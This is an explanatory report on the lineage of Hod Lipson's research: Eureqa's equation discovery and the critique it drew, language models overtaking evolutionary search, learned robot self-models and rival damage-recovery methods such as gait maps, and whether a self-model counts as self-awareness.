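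The entry for Hillar and Sommer's paper in an online bibliography of genetic programming, the field that symbolic regression comes from, points to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. No rebuttal can fix the score as printed, but the software may still have worked as Schmidt and Lipson reported.

The abstract's claim is also too strong because Schmidt and Lipson converted the marker positions into joint angles before the search began, which takes some geometry and knowledge of how the pendulum moves. They supplied sines and cosines as well, without which the software could only approximate the single pendulum's law with powers of the angle.

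### Eureqa, Nutonian and DataRobot

Schmidt and Lipson released the software for free in 2009 under the name Eureqa. People had downloaded it more than 25,000 times by 2012, according to an article quoted in the Genetic Programming Bibliography. On its page, the laboratory later reported more than 40,000 users, including many Fortune 500 companies. Innovators Under 35's *Michael Schmidt* (2014) reports that astronomers used Eureqa to characterize galaxies and doctors used it to predict which children would have acute appendicitis.

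Not every user made a discovery with the software. A former user who replied to Antti Savinainen on a mailing list for physics teachers regretted that he had never had a "Eureka" moment with it.

Schmidt finished his doctorate in 2011 and founded Nutonian that year to sell the software, which stayed free for academic use. The company raised $4 million in 2013. DataRobot, which sells tools for building predictive models automatically, bought Nutonian in May 2017. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Michael D Schmidt* lists one more conference paper from that year, written with Dylan Sherry, on testing automated modeling for industry. An undated WGBH biography, *Michael Schmidt*, lists him as chief data scientist at DataRobot.

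### Evolution against language models

Eureqa led the field for about a decade. *AI Feynman* (2019) introduced a rival method but called Schmidt and Lipson's algorithm by far the most successful of the earlier methods.

Language models have since overtaken this kind of search on at least some problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with PySR at recovering the equations of nonlinear physical systems from data. PySR is a widely used program that evolves formulas much as Eureqa did. The language models all proposed formulas inside the same framework, with the same prompt and number of rounds. All four were markedly more accurate than PySR, and their errors were mostly lower. Newer models have replaced these four, so the gap is probably wider now.

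The method still proposes a formula and checks it against data, but the proposals now come from a language model, which draws on an enormous amount of text, much of it about physics. That is far more prior knowledge than Hillar and Sommer objected to. It helps when the unknown law resembles known ones, but it also makes success on a textbook-like system weaker evidence that the method could find a law nobody has written down.

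Researchers still use the older algorithms for comparison. *SymbolicLM* (2026), which trains a language model specifically for symbolic regression, includes Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 and 2010 methods among its baselines. The 2010 method protects new formulas from having to compete too early with older, better-tuned ones.

### Finding the variables first

All of these methods start with variables that a person has chosen. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to get the variables from video instead. Lipson was the senior author, and *Nature Computational Science* published the paper in 2022.

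State variables are the numbers that completely describe a system at one moment, with nothing redundant. A video frame of a single pendulum may have thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, are enough to predict the next frame. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each scene into a short list of numbers and predict upcoming frames from it. They then estimated how many of those numbers could vary independently, and trained a second network to compress the scene into that many.

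A rigid double pendulum has four state variables: two angles and two angular velocities. The method estimated about 4.7 from video, which rounds to five, but the team considered it close enough. It also gave estimates for systems such as flames, which have no agreed list of variables.

The variables themselves were harder to interpret. Two of the double pendulum's four variables roughly matched the angles of its arms, but the team couldn't identify the other two. Any method of this kind is likely to have this problem, because a system has many equally good sets of variables. For a single pendulum, the angle plus the velocity and the angle minus the velocity carry the same information as the angle and velocity, and training a network only to predict doesn't favor the pair a physicist would use. Unlike the 2009 software, which gave readable laws for variables that people had picked, the video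 method found its own variables but no readable law.

*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, treats the choice of state variables as the main unsolved problem in equation discovery. It describes the approach of Chen and colleagues as highly effective but notes that many challenges remain.

Chen has continued this work at Duke with Samuel Moore and Brian Mann. Their method looks for a small set of variables in which a complicated system follows linear equations, where effects add up. Mathematicians have good tools for linear equations, so researchers can use them to predict the system's long-term behavior and find the states in which it settles, even if the variables have no familiar names.

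## How often are the self-modeling papers cited, and what has been built on them?

No reliable citation counts were found for the self-modeling papers of 2006, 2019, 2022 and 2025, or for the 2009 paper on finding equations. An undated aggregator page gives a count for the 2006 paper, but it is of little use because citation counts keep growing. A fair comparison of the five papers would use counts from one index on the same day.

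Mixing citation counts from several indexes wouldn't help, because each index covers different material. Google Scholar includes theses, preprints and other documents from the web. Scopus and Web of Science cover selected journals, books and conference proceedings, so their counts are usually lower. An index can also split a paper's count by treating two versions of its title as separate papers. The preprint of Chen's whole-body paper is titled *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, but later reference lists call the journal version "Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies".

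Even an accurate citation count would combine papers that mention the 2006 robot only briefly, papers that test a rival method against it, and papers that build on it. It would also include the laboratory's citations of its own work, which aren't evidence that anyone outside the group uses the ideas.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

The 2006 robot first inferred how its body had been damaged and then designed a gait to suit. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), Koos, Cully and Mouret, a group in Paris, tested whether this diagnosis was necessary. They gave a six-legged robot with 18 motorized joints a simulation of its undamaged body and did not update the simulation when the robot broke.

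The software looks for gaits that do well in simulation and tries a few of them on the real robot. A gait that relies on a broken leg does far worse in reality than in simulation. The software learns from these gaps to predict which other gaits will also do worse in reality, and avoids them without ever identifying the broken part. With 25 tests and 20 minutes in total, this approach consistently outperformed the 2006 method and two general-purpose ways of learning a gait.

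Koos and colleagues criticized the 2006 method for needing a lot of computing and for sometimes using tests to refine parts of the self-model that don't matter for walking. They also argued that even with an accurate self-model, the software could design a gait that works in simulation but fails on the ground. And they questioned whether a robot should revise its whole self-model for what may be a temporary problem.

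Their description of the starfish experiment has 16 candidate models, 15 tests and an external camera, but the original used 15 models, 16 tests and onboard tilt sensors. These differences are small, but the fairness of the comparison depends on how accurately they reproduced the rival method.

Cully and Mouret then worked with Danesh Tarapore and Jeff Clune on a faster method, which *Nature* published in 2015. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes how the method prepares a robot before anything breaks. Software simulates millions of gaits on the intact body and sorts them by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. Each leg's share can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The software keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits.

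If the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed with a depth camera. The software corrects its prediction for that gait and, by a smaller amount, for nearby gaits on the map, which use the legs in similar ways. It then picks another gait to test, with some preference for those whose speed is still uncertain. The search stops when a tested gait exceeds 90 percent of the best speed predicted on the map.

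Suppose the map has only three gaits (the speeds are invented). Gaits A and B rely heavily on the front left leg and have predicted speeds of 0.30 and 0.29 meters per second. Gait C hardly uses that leg and has a predicted speed of 0.22. The leg breaks, and the robot reaches only 0.05 with gait A. The software lowers its prediction for B to 0.10 without testing it, but barely changes its prediction for C, which is far from A on the map. The robot then tries C and reaches 0.21, which is fast enough to end the search. It has recovered in two trials without the software recording which leg broke.

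On the real robot, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. Most runs took between 24 and 134 seconds and between 3 and 16 trials. The median speeds for the four kinds of damage were:

| Damage | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
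| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it doesn't adjust for damage. A better comparison is the same kind of trial-and-error search run without the map, which found no working gait. The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm across 14 different combinations of stuck or misaligned joints, usually in under 30 seconds.

The article lists Clune at the University of Wyoming, which doesn't establish whether he had ever worked in Lipson's laboratory. But Clune, Mouret and Lipson published a paper together in 2013 on the evolution of modular networks, so the gait map isn't entirely an outsiders' response to self-modeling.

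Cully and colleagues cite the 2006 paper only in passing. In one place, they group its robot with machines that diagnose a fault and then choose a ready-made plan, which is inaccurate because its software designed a new gait after the damage. Elsewhere, they cite its method as a way to get the simulator that the map requires.

That is a large concession. The gait map removes the need to diagnose damage, but someone still has to supply an accurate model of the intact body, or the robot has to learn one. The map also covers only one task, and each entry is the best gait for an undamaged robot. If a damaged robot needs a movement that would have worked poorly before, the map may not contain it. A robot that has to reach around a lamp as well as walk would need a second map, while a good enough self-model could serve for both. Every trial is also a physical attempt at walking, which worried Bongard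 in the case of a rover near a cliff.

For a robot that only has to keep walking, the gait map still looks like the better choice. The 2006 loop often settled on the wrong model of the robot's body, and a diagnosis is useful only if it changes what the robot does next. Some researchers returned to diagnosis to guide how the robot adapts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) rejects the assumption behind the gait maps and has the robot identify the damage first.

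### Recent self-models, related and unrelated

In June 2025, *Nature* published *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that resembles Chen's whole-body model. A robot makes random movements in front of cameras, and a neural network learns where the robot's body is and how it moves. The resemblance probably owes more to shared computer vision tools than to the laboratory's influence. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite only one of the laboratory's self-modeling papers, Chen's, and they cite it as a contrast, objecting that it assumes precise sensors inside the robot, which soft robots don't have. Their co-author Boyuan Chen is a doctoral student at MIT, not Lipson's former student of the same name, who is at Duke.

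Their network works from a camera image instead of joint angles. For any point x on the robot, it predicts how a small change in the motor commands would move that point:

δx = J(x, I) δu

Here I is the current image, δu is the change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much movement each command produces per unit of change. If one extra unit of air pressure moves a fingertip 2 mm to the left, a controller should add 1.5 units to move it 3 mm to the left.

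Training Li's system takes two to three hours of video from 12 depth cameras. It then needs only one ordinary camera and updates its commands about 12 times a second. It closed a 16-joint robot hand with errors under 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. It also kept a soft platform on course, without retraining, after the team attached 350 grams of weights to it. Columbia's robots needed new data after every change to their bodies, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Li's system gets constant feedback from its camera. Feedback had helped Kwiatkowski's arm too.

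*Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) uses the laboratory's work much more directly. It repeats Hu's single-camera experiments with the original data and code, then tries the method on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered scenes. Hu's model needs clean silhouettes, which are hard to get in a workshop, so the 2025 system cleans up each image and separates the robot from its surroundings before the self-modeling begins.

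Another weakness is that Chen's network doesn't show which segment of the arm fills a given point. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), which cites both Chen's paper and Kwiatkowski's thesis, points out the same problem in an earlier occupancy model. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs. When the blobs belong to particular segments, the software can follow each segment as the robot moves.

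In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), Xu Chen of Sun Yat-sen University and Tan also start from such blobs, but they add explicit joint axes. Images and joint readings show which blobs move together, and a few measured positions of the end effector fix where each joint's axis lies. This produces ordinary kinematic equations, much like those an engineer would write for a factory arm. On a real six-joint arm, the median error in predicting the end effector's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model.

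A learned self-model has outperformed the kind of model it was supposed to replace, at least on one arm and with some help from outside measurements. Chen and Tan warn that a model can fit images well and still have the kinematics wrong. Hu's measured results don't rule out this problem, because they compare only two-dimensional images.

### A humanoid that has to find itself first

The arms at Columbia were the only bodies in view, so their software never had to determine which body to model. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), Yurun Chen, Gao and colleagues studied robots that do have to determine this, because other bodies are also in view. Most of the team works in China, and none of them is a former student of Lipson's. They cite the whole line of self-modeling papers from 2006 to 2025, and their self-model extends Hu's.

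Their robot is a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid 1.32 meters tall with 29 degrees of freedom. One fixed camera films it from about two meters away, with a person in the same scene. An existing program cuts out the outline of each body. The software then has to work out which outline matches the robot's joint angles and the direction it is facing, without any labels showing the right one.

The joint readings fit one of the outlines in a picture taken at the same moment, but they usually fit none in a picture taken at another time. One network turns the readings into 16 numbers, a second does the same for each outline, and the software measures how well the two sets match. Training adjusts the networks so that the readings match the picture taken at the same moment better than they match other pictures.

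Suppose the robot has its left arm up in one picture and down in the next, while the person stands with folded arms in both. A network can match the right picture to a raised arm only by using the robot's part of the image. Over thousands of pictures, training therefore favors the outline that changes along with the joint readings.

The software chose correctly in 99.69 percent of the pictures with a person. It could have done so just by learning what a robot looks like, so the team ran a second test with two identical humanoids, and it scored 99.50 percent. The second test was in simulation, and the team paired outlines from separate recordings instead of recording two robots together.

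The first figure may be slightly inflated, because the same 99.69 percent is the validation score of the best settings in the team's comparison of design choices. The method is also sensitive to how many numbers it uses per outline. Accuracy fell to 93.4 percent with 32 numbers instead of 16, and to 75.4 percent with 8.

General-purpose AI models did badly at the same task. GPT-5.5 scored 43 percent with a person in the picture and 62 percent with a second robot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63 and 59 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. These models had no training on this robot, and newer ones have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence about what such models can do now. The team describes all the general-purpose models as at or barely above chance, although an older one, LLaVA, reached 77 percent with a person in the picture.

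The chosen outlines then serve as training data for a three-dimensional self-model. Its predictions overlapped the true body by 90 percent, the same as when the team supplied perfect labels. Frequent labeling errors blur the model by mixing another body with the robot's own. When the team deliberately made 10 percent of the labels wrong, the overlap fell to 87 percent, and with 40 percent wrong it fell to 52 percent.

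The team also enlarged Hu's network to handle 29 joints and trained it on the same data, but it did worse than their own. According to Columbia Engineering, Bongard had said that the learning methods behind Chen's arm scale up well. This result supports a weaker version of that claim, since the idea carried over to a humanoid but the network needed a redesign. The new network handles the torso, arms and legs separately, so its designers built some knowledge of the body plan into it in advance.

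In the physical tests, a person placed a small night-light on a table and the robot reached for it with its left arm. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, meaning the center of its hand came within 10 cm of the light. The average distance was 5.1 cm, about ten times the error of Chen's four-joint arm but close enough to switch the light on because the hand is 14 cm long. The robot then reached through a 20 cm wide hole in a board in 10 of 14 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate for this task could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to nearly 90 percent.

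The humanoid could also copy a person's pose, with an average error of 3.6 cm, but only while something held it up. Like Chen's model, this one leaves out weight, so it can't help the robot balance.

### Is a self-model a form of self-awareness?

Lipson has long presented this research as a step toward self-aware machines. Evarts reported that in 2019 he and Kwiatkowski called their arm's ability to imagine itself crude but "on the path to machine self-awareness". They conjectured that human self-awareness may have evolved because of the same advantage. They also warned that self-awareness "implies some loss of control" and should be handled with care.

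Three years later, Lipson used stronger wording in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), saying that "self-modeling is a primitive form of self-awareness." He reasoned that a robot, animal or person with an accurate self-model functions better and makes better decisions. He called the robot's self-awareness a start, though "trivial compared to that of humans."

This argument shows only that a self-model is useful, which doesn't imply awareness. A parking system works better if it has the car's exact length, but few people would call the car self-aware. Lipson could answer that the robot learned its own dimensions and can revise them. That is a real difference, but it concerns where the information came from.

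These robots have some self-awareness if the term means having usable information about one's own body. Other definitions require experience, or thinking of oneself as a subject, and none of the experiments measured either. Lipson sees the term's vagueness as a reason to build robots, because doing so forces researchers to turn loose ideas about the self into "concrete algorithms and mechanisms."

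I found no consciousness researcher who had directly assessed Lipson's claim. Roboticists who cite the papers tend to use their vocabulary without addressing the larger claim. Koos and colleagues took their definition of a self-model partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, including the condition that it be "accessible to introspection", and then used a self-model as a component of a walking robot. Yurun Chen and colleagues define the self as whichever visible body changes in step with the robot's internal readings, a definition a robot can meet without experiencing anything.

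Publicity for other groups' work uses similar language. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* credits Li's system with "a kind of bodily self-awareness", although the *Nature* article is about control. The 2006 robot had prompted a commentary in *Science* by Christoph Adami titled "What do robots dream of?", but according to Conscious Robots' summary, he argued that robots with up-to-date models of their own structure may adapt better.

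Lipson also makes that practical case, which doesn't depend on awareness. He told Columbia Engineering in 2025 that people can't "constantly baby these robots". In 2019, he and Kwiatkowski were exploring a more ambitious question, whether a robot could model its own mind as well as its body. The self-models of 2022 and 2025 don't include a model of the robot's mind.
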